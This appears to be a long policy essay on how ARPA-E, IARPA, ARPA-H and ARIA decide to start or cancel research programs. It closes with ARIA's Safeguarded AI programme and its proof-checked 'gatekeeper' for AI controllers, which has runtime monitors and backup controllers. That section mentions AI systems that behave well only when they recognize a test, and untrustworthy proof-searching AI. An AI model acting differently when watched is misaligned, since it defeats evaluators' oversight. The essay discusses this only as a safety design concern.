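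The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Finding out whether ending projects helps would take similar projects that ARPA-E funded and then left alone. The Academies thought that building a control group for a government program would be extremely difficult. The law is also an obstacle, because it requires go/no-go milestones, so the agency could hardly exempt some projects at random. Goldstein, in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone*, called for comparing the success of the agency's start-ups with that of less risky research. This would help Congress decide whether to keep ARPA-E, but it would test the combined effect of the agency's choice of companies, its money and its management.

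Managers stay for about three years, and 70% of projects had at least one change of manager. If managers tend to be too attached to their projects to stop them, a newcomer who didn't choose a project should find it easier to end. After allowing for the size and length of the award and the type of organization, the consultants found no relationship between a change of manager and early termination, but with only 25 terminations they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

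The evidence for letting managers choose which projects to start is slightly stronger. About half of the funded projects (49%) would not have been funded if ARPA-E had ranked applications only by reviewers' scores, and the committee saw no sign that these projects did worse in the short term. It warned that too few projects had been completed for a proper statistical test.

### Where a price per kilowatt-hour misleads

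Energy projects suit exams because the quantity measured is close to what people want. Someone choosing between an electric and a gasoline car cares about the price of the battery, even if she doesn't know the figure per kilowatt-hour. Any competent laboratory can measure how much energy a cell stores. A team may submit its best cell, but the cell won't perform better because it is being tested.

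Cost is harder to check than energy. Nobody can measure the factory price of a battery that exists only as a few cells made by hand. A team has to estimate it by assuming a price for the materials, a production volume and the share of cells that will be usable. An optimistic assumption about any of these can bring the estimate under the target. Similarly, for the MOSAIC targets, an engineer can measure an array's efficiency and height, but its production cost and "projected" loss of performance are forecasts.

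Even an honest forecast assumes that somebody will build the factory, so a project can meet every target in the laboratory and still lead to a product that nobody manufactures. DARPA has the military as a likely first customer, while ARPA-E's teams have to find companies or investors. The Academies considered it unreasonable to expect a technology to go from concept to market within the three years of a typical project. In 2021 ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wrote that ARPA-E had had limited success in getting inventions from proof of concept to commercial scale. Since about 2011, the agency has assigned commercial advisers to its projects, and it later added a program called SCALEUP for the move to commercial scale.

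One useful test of a project is whether anyone else will pay for the next step. After a program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, the Department of Energy's fossil fuel office reviewed the results and funded 3 of the 15 projects. The office had its own budget to protect and no stake in the original targets. But this test comes too late to guide the work, and its result depends on what the next funder wants.

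Targets based on today's market can also be unfair to young technologies. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research on "nascent S-curves", meaning technologies in the slow early stage before performance climbs steeply and then levels off. At that stage a new battery is usually worse than the established one, so a strict cost milestone in the second year would end some projects that deserved to continue. This is a good reason to leave managers some discretion, although people can use the same argument to excuse any failing project.

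The other difficulty is that drivers want more than a cheap battery. Cheeseman's program, which ARPA-E announced in 2022 with $45 million, still has a cost target, but it also aims for faster charging, partly for the 37% of Americans who may not be able to charge at home. It also aims to halve batteries' loss of performance in the cold and of capacity with age. Besides cost, BEEST had mainly aimed for range, which it pursued through energy density.

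In her 2022 slides, Cheeseman compared two electric cars leaving Orlando at 6 a.m. for Washington, 860 miles away. One costs $40,000, has a range of 400 miles and takes an hour to charge. The other costs $30,000 and has half the range, but charges in 15 minutes. The cheaper car arrives at 8:22 p.m., 15 minutes before the other.

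## IARPA and ARPA-H: questions added about misuse and access

ARPA-E tests whether an energy technology works and tries to estimate what it would cost. Hardly anyone would misuse a cheap battery, but intelligence agencies also have to consider that an opponent can steal or copy a technology that works. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, works in much the same way as DARPA, as its director, Jason Matheny, explained to Eaves (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Matheny wanted its program managers to think about the harm a successful program could do.

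### Matheny's questions

Matheny added one question to the catechism, according to The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?*, a summary of an online discussion among former officials of DARPA and similar agencies. Managers had to say how a program might be "misperceived or misused" and how the agency could prevent that. Misperception matters in this field because a foreign government may react to what it thinks a program is for.

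He also wrote a longer list for his managers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, printed it at the end of *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the think tank CNAS on the risks of pursuing military superiority through technology. Danzig expected the US to lose control of some of what it creates, through accidents, sabotage or unforeseen effects. Lisa Margonelli's *Innovation’s New Catechism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, traces the misuse question back to this list and quotes one of its items: "If the technology is leaked, stolen, or copied, would we regret having developed it?"

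In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*, Matheny described what IARPA asked its managers in his own words:

- If nobody could assure them that the technology would stay secret forever, would they regret having invented it?
- Did it have built-in safeguards, so that an opponent could not use it against the US even after a leak?
- Would it help the US more than it helped others?
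- Could any misuse be catastrophic in itself?

The regret question is much harder to evade than the one Matheny added to the catechism. Almost any manager can answer Matheny's question with a paragraph about possible misuse and the precautions against it. But the regret question requires a yes or a no, and a yes is a reason not to start. Its premise is also that security has already failed, so a manager can't answer it by promising good security.

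In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, a former IARPA official said the agency also weighed the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy before starting any program. Secrecy could exclude people the agency needed, because most academics have no security clearance.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these answers ever stopped a program, because proposals dropped before approval usually leave no public record, especially at an intelligence agency.

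### When success is the danger

DARPA's question about risk concerns the ways a program might fail, whereas misuse becomes possible only if it succeeds. Let p be the program's chance of success, B the benefit if it succeeds, m the chance that someone then misuses the result, H the harm from that misuse, and C the cost. The expected value of the program is

p(B − mH) − C.

Suppose a program's benefit is $10 billion and the harm from its misuse would be $1 trillion. The expected harm equals the benefit when the chance of misuse is 1%. A manager who puts the chance at 0.5% should go ahead if the program is cheap enough, and one who puts it at 2% should refuse whatever the program costs. Both probabilities would be guesses, and the decision depends almost entirely on which one the agency accepts.

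At 2%, a higher chance of success makes the program worse, and each extra percentage point lowers its expected value by $100 million. An ordinary midterm exam would then do harm by ending the programs that were going to fail harmlessly and continuing the ones that were going to work.

This calculation assumes that nobody else would develop the technology. John Garofolo, who created an early AI program at IARPA, later asked what would happen if nobody pursued the concept, as he recalled in a comment on The Learning Agency's summary in January 2026. If a rival is about to build it, refusing prevents less harm. A proposer can always say that a rival is close, though, so the answer needs evidence.

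Margonelli objects to the emphasis on danger because people who take over a technology may also do good with it that its inventors never imagined. She gives the example of Tracy Dixon-Salazar, who earned a doctorate in neuroscience and genetics to understand her daughter's epilepsy. Her analysis of her daughter's genes eventually led to a drug that drastically reduced the seizures. Margonelli would therefore also ask how outsiders might use a program's results in ways that exceed its creators' hopes. This seems a fair addition to the question about importance, but it doesn't help much with the decision above, where a small chance of a very large harm outweighs the ordinary benefits.

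### ARPA-H adds two questions and drops them

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) started in 2022 within the US Department of Health and Human Services. It adopted a ten-question version of the catechism. The ninth question was about equitable access, meaning how a program would handle cost, accessibility and user experience so that everyone could benefit from the result. The tenth was Matheny's question about misperception and misuse.

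ARPA-H's *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), a guide for people proposing programs, covered access and misuse in detail. On access, candidates had to consider whether patients could afford and get to the product, and whether it would suit people with poor eyesight or limited movement. On misuse, they had to consider how the public and other countries might misread the program and whether "bad actors" could exploit its results. ARPA-H also wanted solutions to misuses that the candidate had not identified.

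The Institute for Progress, a think tank, welcomed the two questions in *Preventing the Misuse of Breakthrough Health Research*, its formal comment to the agency. The institute pointed out that rare accidents add up across many laboratories. Experts had put the chance of an infection at a high-containment laboratory at 0.2% or more a year, and the US had over 1,300 such laboratories, which implies at least two or three infections a year.

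Neither question is on ARPA-H's current list. *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (ARPA-H, August 2026) has eight questions, close to DARPA's. The agency also cut the parts of the old risk question that dealt with dual use (peaceful technology that could be used for harm), health inequities and civil rights. The University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* form for fiscal 2025 still has all ten questions, which suggests that the change came later, though universities don't always update their forms promptly.

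ARPA-H had changed directors in 2025, but it did not explain the cuts in its guide. Politics could well explain why the access question was cut. ARPA-H's *ARPA-101* describes the agency's work as aligned with the administration's priorities, and the new administration disliked the word "equity". Politics is a weaker explanation for cutting the misuse question, which came from an intelligence agency. Someone may simply have wanted the list to look like DARPA's.

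Candidates must still address access in part, by considering whether the public health insurers will help make a treatment affordable, but ARPA-H now treats this as a risk to adoption. The exams are now slightly stricter because the measures of success should show that a program is overcoming the limits of current practice that candidates describe in their second answer. In the one-page first application, candidates use 99% of the space on the first four questions and say very little about risk. They develop their answers on time, cost and exams only if they advance.

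### NITRO's answers

ARPA-H's first program, Novel Innovations for Tissue Regeneration in Osteoarthritis (NITRO), began while the agency still had ten questions on its list. It aimed to make joints heal themselves. Osteoarthritis, in which cartilage and the bone beneath it break down, affects 32.5 million American adults. Doctors can relieve the pain and eventually replace the joint with metal and plastic, but no drug reverses the damage. Ross Uhrich, a dentist by training, managed the program.

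The ARPA-H's *Novel Innovations for Tissue Regeneration in Osteoarthritis (NITRO)* (2023) announcement called for injected treatments that regrow bone and cartilage, and for replacement knees made of living tissue. It set these targets over five years:

| Stage | Injected treatments | Living knees |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, 24 months | Regrow damaged tissue to a healthy state in the laboratory or small animals | Make one from donor cells and one from the patient's own cells, both able to bear weight |
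| Animal tests, 18 months | Pain below 3 out of 10; full function within 3 months in at least 85% of cases | Full function within 4 to 6 weeks and stability for a year, each in at least 85% of cases |
| First human trials, 18 months | Meet all the earlier targets in people | Meet all the earlier targets in people |

These are demanding targets, and several are easy to check. Pain is harder to check because patients usually mark the pain scale themselves, which an animal can't do, so somebody else has to judge it in the second stage. In *Making Joints Heal Themselves*, Uhrich (2023) compared the targets with current care in a chart labeled "Predictions, not factual data."

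ARPA-H also had to create part of the exam. Researchers disagreed about which large animal best represents human osteoarthritis, so the agency planned a series of meetings to agree on one. It encouraged the competing teams to take part, although each would benefit from an animal that suited its treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was also to attend. The FDA provides a stronger check because it has no stake in NITRO's success, and a team needs its agreement before testing a drug in people.

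The formal go/no-go review came 12 months into the animal stage. Uhrich said in the Arthritis Foundation's *A Visionary Approach to OA* that teams that weren't meeting the metrics would not continue in the program.

The access question affected these rules. Each team needed a full-time equity officer, who would hold sessions with patients and plan how to bring the treatments into standard care at no more than a quarter of the present cost. The officer also set the team's equity targets, and a team that missed them "may also" receive a no-go. But an officer attached to the team has a reason to choose targets it can meet.

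ARPA-H set the trial enrollment targets itself. More than half the participants had to be women, and each of six ethnic groups had a required share, within five percentage points. For example, multiracial patients were to make up 20.7%, Native Americans and Alaska Natives 20.1%, and White patients 18.6%. ARPA-H said these shares reflected the distribution of arthritis in the US, but it had derived them from how common arthritis is within each group, without accounting for the groups' sizes. Native Americans are a few percent of the population at most, so they can't be a fifth of its arthritis patients. Enrolling similar numbers from each group may be sensible, since a small group would otherwise contribute too few people to learn from, but this is a different aim from the one ARPA-H stated.

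Matheny's question had no comparable effect. NITRO's metrics include no test for misuse. That is probably reasonable for a treatment meant to regrow knee tissue, but it makes the program little evidence of how ARPA-H would have handled a dangerous one.

About two years into the work, ARPA-H announced that NITRO teams had regenerated cartilage and bone in animals and that the first human trials were about 18 months away. Five teams had started, according to Rehab Management's *UCLA Health Awarded up to $12.3M to Develop New Osteoarthritis Treatments*. The announcement named teams at Duke, the University of Colorado Boulder and Columbia, but did not mention two of the original leaders, Washington University in St. Louis and Case Western Reserve. Those two have probably left, since ARPA-H described choosing teams for continued funding. Losing two of five would be a much higher rate than the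 6% of projects that ARPA-E ended early, although five teams are too few for a real comparison.

ARPA-H's announcement included no figures for pain, function or success rates, so outsiders can't compare the results with the targets. The go/no-go review was originally scheduled for the end of September 2026, and the agency does not appear to have published an outcome. In the same announcement, made under its new director, Alicia Jackson, ARPA-H confirmed that more than half of trial participants must be women and that enrollment must reflect the people most affected, including Native Americans. The access question was no longer on the agency's list by August 2026, but NITRO teams already had to meet conditions based on it.

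### Should an agency stick to its list?

Adam Russell, an anthropologist who managed programs at IARPA and DARPA, led ARPA-H in its first months. In an essay for Issues in Science and Technology (2023), he argued that such an agency should be "catechommitted", his word for sticking to a clear framework when it says yes or no to programs. Governments tend never to end anything, and he thinks the catechism gives officials a principled way to be ruthless. He complained that too many people called the questions merely suggestive, and thought it worse when people decided by instinct and wrote the answers afterward. An agency that does this misrepresents how it makes decisions, and the people it turns down have good reason to distrust it.

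Russell calls this a prediction and suggests how to test it. He would first ask whether an agency has had failures as well as successes while following the same procedure, then whether following it correlates with major results. He wants agencies to judge their process as well as their outcomes, because a good decision can turn out badly. He also proposes recording managers' forecasts for their own programs, estimating each project's risk, tracking failure rates and holding postmortems. He admits that secrecy and staff turnover make the data hard to collect.

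The first test is too easy because almost any agency that takes risks will have some of each. The second is the right test, but it would take a very long time. Russell reports an unofficial consensus that 5% to 30% of programs succeed. If committed agencies succeeded 20% of the time and others 10%, each group would need about 200 finished programs before a standard statistical test could reliably detect the difference.

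An easier test would check whether people wrote the answers after the decision. If an agency dates each draft, it can count how many proposals changed or were dropped between the first set of answers and approval. That number should be close to zero if the answers came after the decision. Heilmeier preferred roughly this measure when he asked how many projects his questions had changed.

Elliott, who replaced his contractors' methods when language models arrived, said in The Learning Agency's discussion that the catechism would never suit every program and that its point was to make people iterate and edit their thoughts. Bob Douglass, another former DARPA manager, called it a useful first filter, with legal, ethical and safety considerations to follow. Russell did not object to agencies adding questions, provided they kept to the list once they had settled on it.

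The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a manager can revise her answers for months and still face a strict decision at the end. It matters when she has finished revising and one answer is still bad. Russell thinks a bad answer should count against the program, but someone who treats the list purely as an aid has no particular reason to stop.

Christian Macedonia, also a former DARPA manager, suggested asking, "Is your program amenable to the Heilmeier framework or should it be considered exempt?" Those claiming exemption would have to explain why. The best argument for allowing exemptions is 1970s AI research on language understanding, which could not be fairly tested within two years but later proved very important. An open exemption is also better than the hidden kind Russell describes, in which the answers for a favored program are filled in afterwards.

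The people most eager for an exemption will include those with the worst answers. Without exams to check for success, hopeless proposals are hard to tell from visionary ones. Macedonia's idea would work better if a program could be exempt from only one question, probably the one about how long the work will take, and had to explain what it would do instead.

### What an added question can stop

An added question can stop a program only if some answers are unacceptable, and ARPA-H never said which answers about misuse would be. As written, its question mostly made proposals longer. It may still have improved some programs, since a manager who has to think about leaks might choose a safer design, which is the kind of benefit Elliott has in mind. But a manager who has spent months on an idea is unlikely to conclude that nobody should pursue it.

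The access question was weaker as written, since hardly anyone proposing a treatment will admit that patients won't be able to afford it. It had more force in NITRO because ARPA-H set numerical targets for access and could remove a team that missed them. But these targets were proxies, and one of them did not measure what the agency said it did.

The risk of misuse is harder to measure, because a program can go for years without causing harm and still be dangerous. The Institute for Progress recommended that ARPA-H set up a separate office for research security, as IARPA had, and reassess the risk of misuse throughout each project. The risk can change because new technologies can combine with a program's results in ways that nobody could have predicted at the start. A manager could at least write down in advance which findings would make the work too dangerous to continue, and let the security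 office decide whether the program had produced them.

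## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and the part it stopped

The director of Safeguarded AI, a British program on making AI systems provably safe, considered what would happen if his results leaked. He expected one part of the work, on machine learning, to make AI easier to misuse if it succeeded, so he planned to give it to a single institution with strict security. In November 2025 the agency that runs the program canceled that part before anyone had won the main contract. It did so because the director had concluded that AI companies would soon produce many of the same capabilities without his help, not because of the risk of misuse.

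The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public funder that Parliament created to back research too speculative for Britain's other funders. It started with £800 million and recruited its first Programme Directors in 2023. Programme Directors have much the same job as DARPA's program managers.

### What DARPA's people told Parliament

On April 14, 2021, a House of Commons committee examining the bill to create ARIA questioned Peter Highnam, DARPA's deputy director, and Regina Dugan, a former DARPA director. Dugan was then running Wellcome Leap, a health research funder whose approach is similar to DARPA's. Amanda Solloway, a government minister, asked Highnam how DARPA decides when to start and stop its work.

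His answer is in the House of Commons transcript *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill (Second sitting)* (2021). He said DARPA makes the case for each project with "the Heilmeier questions", and he called answering them well the creative act in the DARPA model. He counted five questions, not eight, so he may have had a shorter list in mind. Projects have an end date, he said, and until then DARPA evaluates them regularly and may change the goals or the people. He added that events in the wider world very rarely overtake a project, but that this would be grounds for ending it.

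Dugan stressed the exams in the Heilmeier questions. Each DARPA program has a goal that is ambitious but measurable and testable, so people can tell at the end whether it succeeded. She also used the questions to argue for independence from ministers. In her view, the hardest thing DARPA does is find a worthwhile outcome that current science could support, and nobody outside the agency can do that by decree.

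Pierre Azoulay of MIT, who has studied the ARPA model, had looked for a mission in the bill and found none. DARPA's managers can answer "Who cares?" by pointing to national defense, and ARPA-E's by pointing to energy. ARIA's directors would have to argue for the importance of each field from scratch. Azoulay also warned that nobody knows which of DARPA's practices a new agency can safely leave out, because only DARPA has followed them for 60 years.

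### ARIA's three tests

ARIA did leave out the list. It uses the substance of the catechism but not the catechism by name. Its own tests appear at the front of the program thesis, the public document in which a Programme Director makes the case for a program. The program must seek a scientific or technical capability that

- changes people's perception of what is possible or valuable
- could bring massive social and economic returns
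- is unlikely to exist without ARIA's intervention.

The tests about perception and returns are both versions of the question about importance. The test about ARIA's intervention is a funder's version of the question about current practice. A researcher asks what today's methods can't do, but ARIA also has to ask whether somebody else is about to overcome those limits. None of the tests covers cost, time or exams, so any answers to those questions have to come from the thesis.

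In an interview published by the Good Science Project, Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, said that research leading to a useful new product, which many funders would consider a big win, "would be a loss for ARIA". ARIA exists to start something larger, such as a new industry or a scientific movement. This helps explain why Safeguarded AI aimed to change what the world's AI researchers believed, and not just to build something that worked.

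### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", wrote the first thesis and published it in February 2024. ARIA said he wanted guarantees for AI like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation, a description Heilmeier would probably have accepted. The thesis is harder to read and soon introduces technical terms such as "σ-compact state spaces".

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) discussed two current ways of checking an AI model before release. In an evaluation, testers put a fixed set of questions to the model and count the unsafe answers. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developer releases the model if they fail. Both can reveal a problem, but neither gives much confidence that there isn't one. If 3,000 test questions produce no unsafe answer, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe answers is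 below about 0.1%, but only for questions drawn in the same way. Users will ask other questions and connect the model to other software in ways that nobody tested.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of a different kind:

for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p.

C is a set of starting conditions for the system's surroundings, I is the collection of all the conditions that people consider plausible, and p is the highest acceptable probability of harm. I is usually infinite. The guarantee covers the worst case in I, whereas an evaluation averages over a sample.

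The "gatekeeper" was his way of getting one. It works roughly like this:

1. Scientists and engineers, with help from AI models of about human ability, write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world (a power grid, say) and a precise statement of what counts as unsafe. People review every change to either.
2. Developers adapt a powerful AI model into a controller for the task. The training favors controllers that are easy to verify as well as good at the job.
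3. Another AI model looks for a proof that the controller stays within the limit under all the conditions in I. A checker, which is a program simple enough for people to verify, accepts or rejects the proof. If the search turns up a case in which the controller fails, developers can add that case to the training.
4. Only a controller with an accepted proof goes into use. While it runs, monitors compare incoming data with the mathematical model, and a backup controller could take over if something looks wrong.

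This relies on proofs being routine to check even when they are extremely hard to find. The AI that looks for the proof can be much cleverer than its users and quite untrustworthy, because the checker will reject a false proof. The gatekeeper also deals with AI systems that behave well only when they recognize a test, because the proof covers conditions that nobody tested.

The proof applies only to the mathematical model, so it doesn't rule out harms that the model omits. Dalrymple wanted the models to cover every way an AI system doing a particular task might cause harm. This may be feasible for a power grid, but it is hard to imagine for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people.

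Choosing the limit is also difficult. In one of Dalrymple's examples, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. If the limit applies to each day of operation, the chance over a year could be as high as about 3.6%. Because the requirement compares the AI with doing nothing, a controller could also satisfy it while failing to prevent an avoidable blackout.

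### Three doubts and three technical areas

Dalrymple admitted that most people thought such guarantees were impossible or impractical. He divided the program into three technical areas, each meant to refute one version of that doubt.

Each of the programme's three areas was meant to answer an objection. The Scaffolding area would provide a language and software that experts who aren't mathematicians could use to write models and safety requirements, in response to people who held that nobody can state formally what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. The Machine Learning area would train a controller in simulation that had proven limits and did better than uncertified rivals, since others thought that an AI system with a proof could never compete with one without. The Applications area would get an organization to run such a system in practice, to answer the objection that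 nobody would use one.

This is a good way to design exams, because each demonstration could fail and each would change a particular person's mind. It is a better answer to the question about novelty than most proposers give, although Dalrymple expected success mainly because he thought AI itself would become good enough to write the models and find the proofs.

### Who would care

As part of the answer, Dalrymple looked for applications that could bring benefits worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, such as balancing electricity supply or planning clinical trials.

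The larger hope was for a scientific consensus on how to deploy advanced AI. Dalrymple imagined countries and companies choosing whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He thought they would cooperate only if the research needed to make AI safe this way took fewer than 15 years and they could earn more than 5% of unrestricted AI's profits in the meantime.

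A revised version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), put the current perception at 30 years and 3%, which left the players in "deadlock", where cooperating isn't worth it even if everybody does. Dalrymple expected that after a successful program people would believe in 13 years and 6%. That would put them in a "stag hunt", where each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do. He thought the true figures might be 10 years and 20%.

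These are assumptions, and the expected perception only narrowly meets both thresholds. If people's estimate after a successful program were 16 years, or 4%, the program would have fallen short of its main purpose. A stag hunt also has a stable outcome in which nobody cooperates because nobody expects the others to. Dalrymple did not describe a way to test whether a consensus had formed.

### Risks, cost, time and exams

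Dalrymple took the risk of misuse more seriously than ARPA-H's short-lived question about it required. A method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also help people with harmful specifications. He therefore wanted the machine-learning team to work under confidentiality agreements, with measures to prevent leaks of the trained models. A board with a duty to humanity would decide what the team could publish. He also saw a risk that the people affected by a system would have no say in its safety requirements, so he set aside work on that problem for social scientists.

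He ended the thesis with the questions he was still trying to answer, about the quickest way to start each area, the best format for the teams' meetings, and whether strong enough machine-learning researchers would come to Britain. He did not ask whether ordinary AI progress would make some of the work unnecessary, although he had written that AI was becoming "exponentially more capable" and his whole plan depended on that growth.

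The program's budget was £59 million, according to ARIA's 2025 corporate plan, *Building for breakthroughs*. The program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

The final exam was a demonstration, in at least one narrow domain, that an AI system could improve on both the performance and the robustness of existing operations. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple preferred domains that scientists already understood, where small differences in starting conditions did not greatly change the outcome and there was an existing method to beat. These conditions are sensible for an exam, but they also favor the domains where the gatekeeper is most likely to work, so success with an electricity grid would be weak evidence that the "universal solution" was viable, which is what he wanted to show.

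The exams for the separate areas varied a lot in quality. Dalrymple planned to judge the mathematicians largely by how much they built on one another's work, a measure that is easy to inflate in a group that meets every quarter and knows how it will be judged. The machine-learning team had a much better exam because the Applications teams would write the benchmarks. Those teams wanted tools that worked and had no obvious reason to go easy on the machine-learning team.

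### Canceling the machine-learning award

ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget, for the machine-learning work and planned to give it all to one non-profit organization. It first offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

Dalrymple described what happened next in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated November 28. When applications were about to close, he told Nora Ammann, then the program's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not choose nobody. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized that he could abandon the competition so late, but he quickly agreed, and Gur approved the decision on a call.

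The program director estimated that the chance of an award was already below half, so stopping the competition saved ARIA less than £9 million on average, along with the time of applicants who would probably have lost. It is worrying that he was going to let the competition finish even though he expected no winner. He had considerable authority and had designed the competition himself, but he had no stopping rule that would have prompted him to reconsider.

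He had changed his mind because AI was progressing so quickly. Over the previous year, four or five leading models in a row had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the capabilities that the team would have developed to arrive soon "by default", so a dedicated team was worth much less than when the program began.

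This part of the programme stopped because Dalrymple expected the answer to "How is it done today?" to change within a year or two. It had not failed any exam, since the team that would have taken one did not exist yet. But the work no longer passed ARIA's own test of being unlikely to happen without its intervention. This is what Highnam had meant by events overtaking a project. The same thing happened to Elliott at DARPA, but only after years of spending on the older methods.

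The evidence for the decision was good but incomplete. METR's measurements cover how well AI systems do long tasks, mostly in software. That is a reasonable proxy for some of the machine-learning team's planned work, such as AI that helps experts write models or searches for proofs, but a much weaker one for training controllers that are easy to verify. AI companies have strong reasons to make their models better at mathematics and programming, but little commercial reason to make the models themselves easier to prove things about. Dalrymple's forecast was therefore probably weakest for the work most specific to his program.

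A stopping rule would not have been hard to write. The Applications teams were going to build benchmarks anyway. ARIA could have run the best available models on early versions every six months and committed to canceling the award if an ordinary model reached an agreed score. This would have given Dalrymple direct evidence about the capabilities in question without a colleague having to ask.

### The applications change too

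In the first half of 2026, ARIA also canceled the next stage of the Applications work, a larger competition. By then several small teams had been looking for places to use a gatekeeper. One, the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA let these projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few.

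ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's web page, explains that faster progress had ended up "falsifying the hypothesis" that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The Applications work was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. If the riskiest models are openly available anyway, a safer alternative does less good because nobody has to use it.

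Faster progress ended the machine-learning competition by making its work redundant, but the program could still have reached its aim with somebody else's models. Open access to dangerous models was a more serious change because it made the aim itself less valuable, and so changed the answer to "What difference will it make?" A program's own results rarely change that answer, and in this case outside events did.

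### The 2026 thesis

Dalrymple stepped down as director after almost three years and became the program's technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, replaced him. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design*, its Programme Directors typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and the time limit forces them to cut projects that aren't working. Dalrymple had already agreed to the biggest cut, which was to his own design, before he stepped down.

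Ammann gave two reasons for the changes in the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026. AI had progressed faster than expected, and a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper had become less likely. She did not explain why, although the consensus had been the most ambitious part of the original case.

Her aim starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it. She cited a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She wants AI agents to produce software, hardware designs and scientific models with proofs that they are correct, and she expects this to make society more resilient.

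| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | AI controllers with a proven limit on the harm they can do | AI-made software, designs and models with checkable proofs |
| Mathematical tools | Scaffolding (TA1) | Tooling (TA1), with a wider scope and more money |
| Machine learning | One award of £18 million (TA2) | Canceled |
| Applications | Electricity, supply chains, clinical trials and others (TA3) | Cybersecurity first (TA2) |
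| Final exam | Beat existing operations in a domain worth billions of pounds | "Credible proof points" on systems that matter |
| Hoped-for result | Consensus on how to deploy advanced AI | Cheaper proofs, a more resilient society |

"TA2" means machine learning in the 2024 thesis and applications in the 2026 thesis, so a statement that ARIA canceled TA2 can be accurate even if ARIA has called for proposals under TA2.

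The £18 million went to the tools, which are to handle a wider range of systems. The software for storing and checking proofs will let many AI agents work in parallel. Research on how people can steer and review this work continued, as did the social scientists' work. ARIA told the existing Tooling teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change.

The final exam became vaguer. Ammann defined success during the program's lifetime as applications that demonstrate the approach on "consequential systems", and a toolkit that makes them possible. She still wanted applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year once in full use, but she no longer required them to outperform existing operations. She made the change because AI progress is uncertain, and she plans to revise regularly what counts as ambitious. Revising the standard avoids the weakness of BEEST's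 fixed battery targets, but it also makes it very hard for the program to fail.

The tools are supposed to let people use AI agents without trusting them blindly, but Ammann also wrote that their benefit still depends on how well aligned and reliable the agents are. She listed as an open question whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. In the 2024 plan, proofs were meant to reduce the need for alignment, whereas in the 2026 plan they help people get good work out of AI systems that are already fairly well aligned.

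### A disciplined stop, or a new use for the tools?

On one reading, ARIA succeeded where research agencies usually fail, by dropping a planned award worth almost a third of the program's budget. The director who had argued for the award quickly agreed to drop it. ARIA published the reason within weeks and later named a hypothesis that had turned out to be wrong. The decision came earlier and cost less than ARPA-E's terminations, which mostly followed missed milestones. ARIA had no reason to stop work on the tools, because they were still useful after the change.

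On the other reading, ARIA kept the tools and then looked for a use for them. The budget is still £59 million. The program set out to limit what AI systems do, but it now mainly checks what they make, which is a different problem. A proof that software is secure against certain attacks doesn't show what the AI that wrote it would do with access to a power grid.

The reason for canceling the machine-learning work also weakens the case for the rest of the program. If AI models will soon be able to write mathematical models and search for proofs by default, they may soon be able to build the proof software too. AI companies are already working on formal proof, and Ammann's reading list includes papers on AI systems that write proofs, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. ARIA applied its test about intervention strictly to the machine-learning work but seems to have applied it less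 strictly to the tools.

Dalrymple gave a partial answer in the November interview. AI companies want hard new tasks for training their models, and open-source tools with a trusted checker would supply them. He argued that such a checker would be much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof must cover every case. The argument in the 2026 thesis is probably stronger. A proof is useful to an institution only if people who did not produce it are willing to rely on it. A regulator, for example, might accept one as part of a company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. An AI company has little reason to build a neutral standard that its rivals and regulators would trust, but a public agency has good reason to build one.

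Each reading fits a different decision. Ending the machine-learning competition was a disciplined stop, though it owed too much to a chance remark. Moving the money to the tools and the applications to cybersecurity amounted to starting a new program, and ARIA did not openly compare that program with other uses for the £18 million. ARIA might well have funded the 2026 thesis even if no earlier program had existed, because the gap between writing software and checking it is growing. But the thesis would then have faced the same scrutiny as a new proposal, and somebody would probably have asked for a better final exam.

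### Cybersecurity and the last year

Cybersecurity does give the individual projects a good exam, because ARIA can pay people to attack the systems they build. Dalrymple pointed to a DARPA program called HACMS, led by Kathleen Fisher, who later succeeded Gur as ARIA's chief executive. HACMS researchers used formal proofs to build software that withstood sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have always taken far more effort for larger systems, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do that work. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

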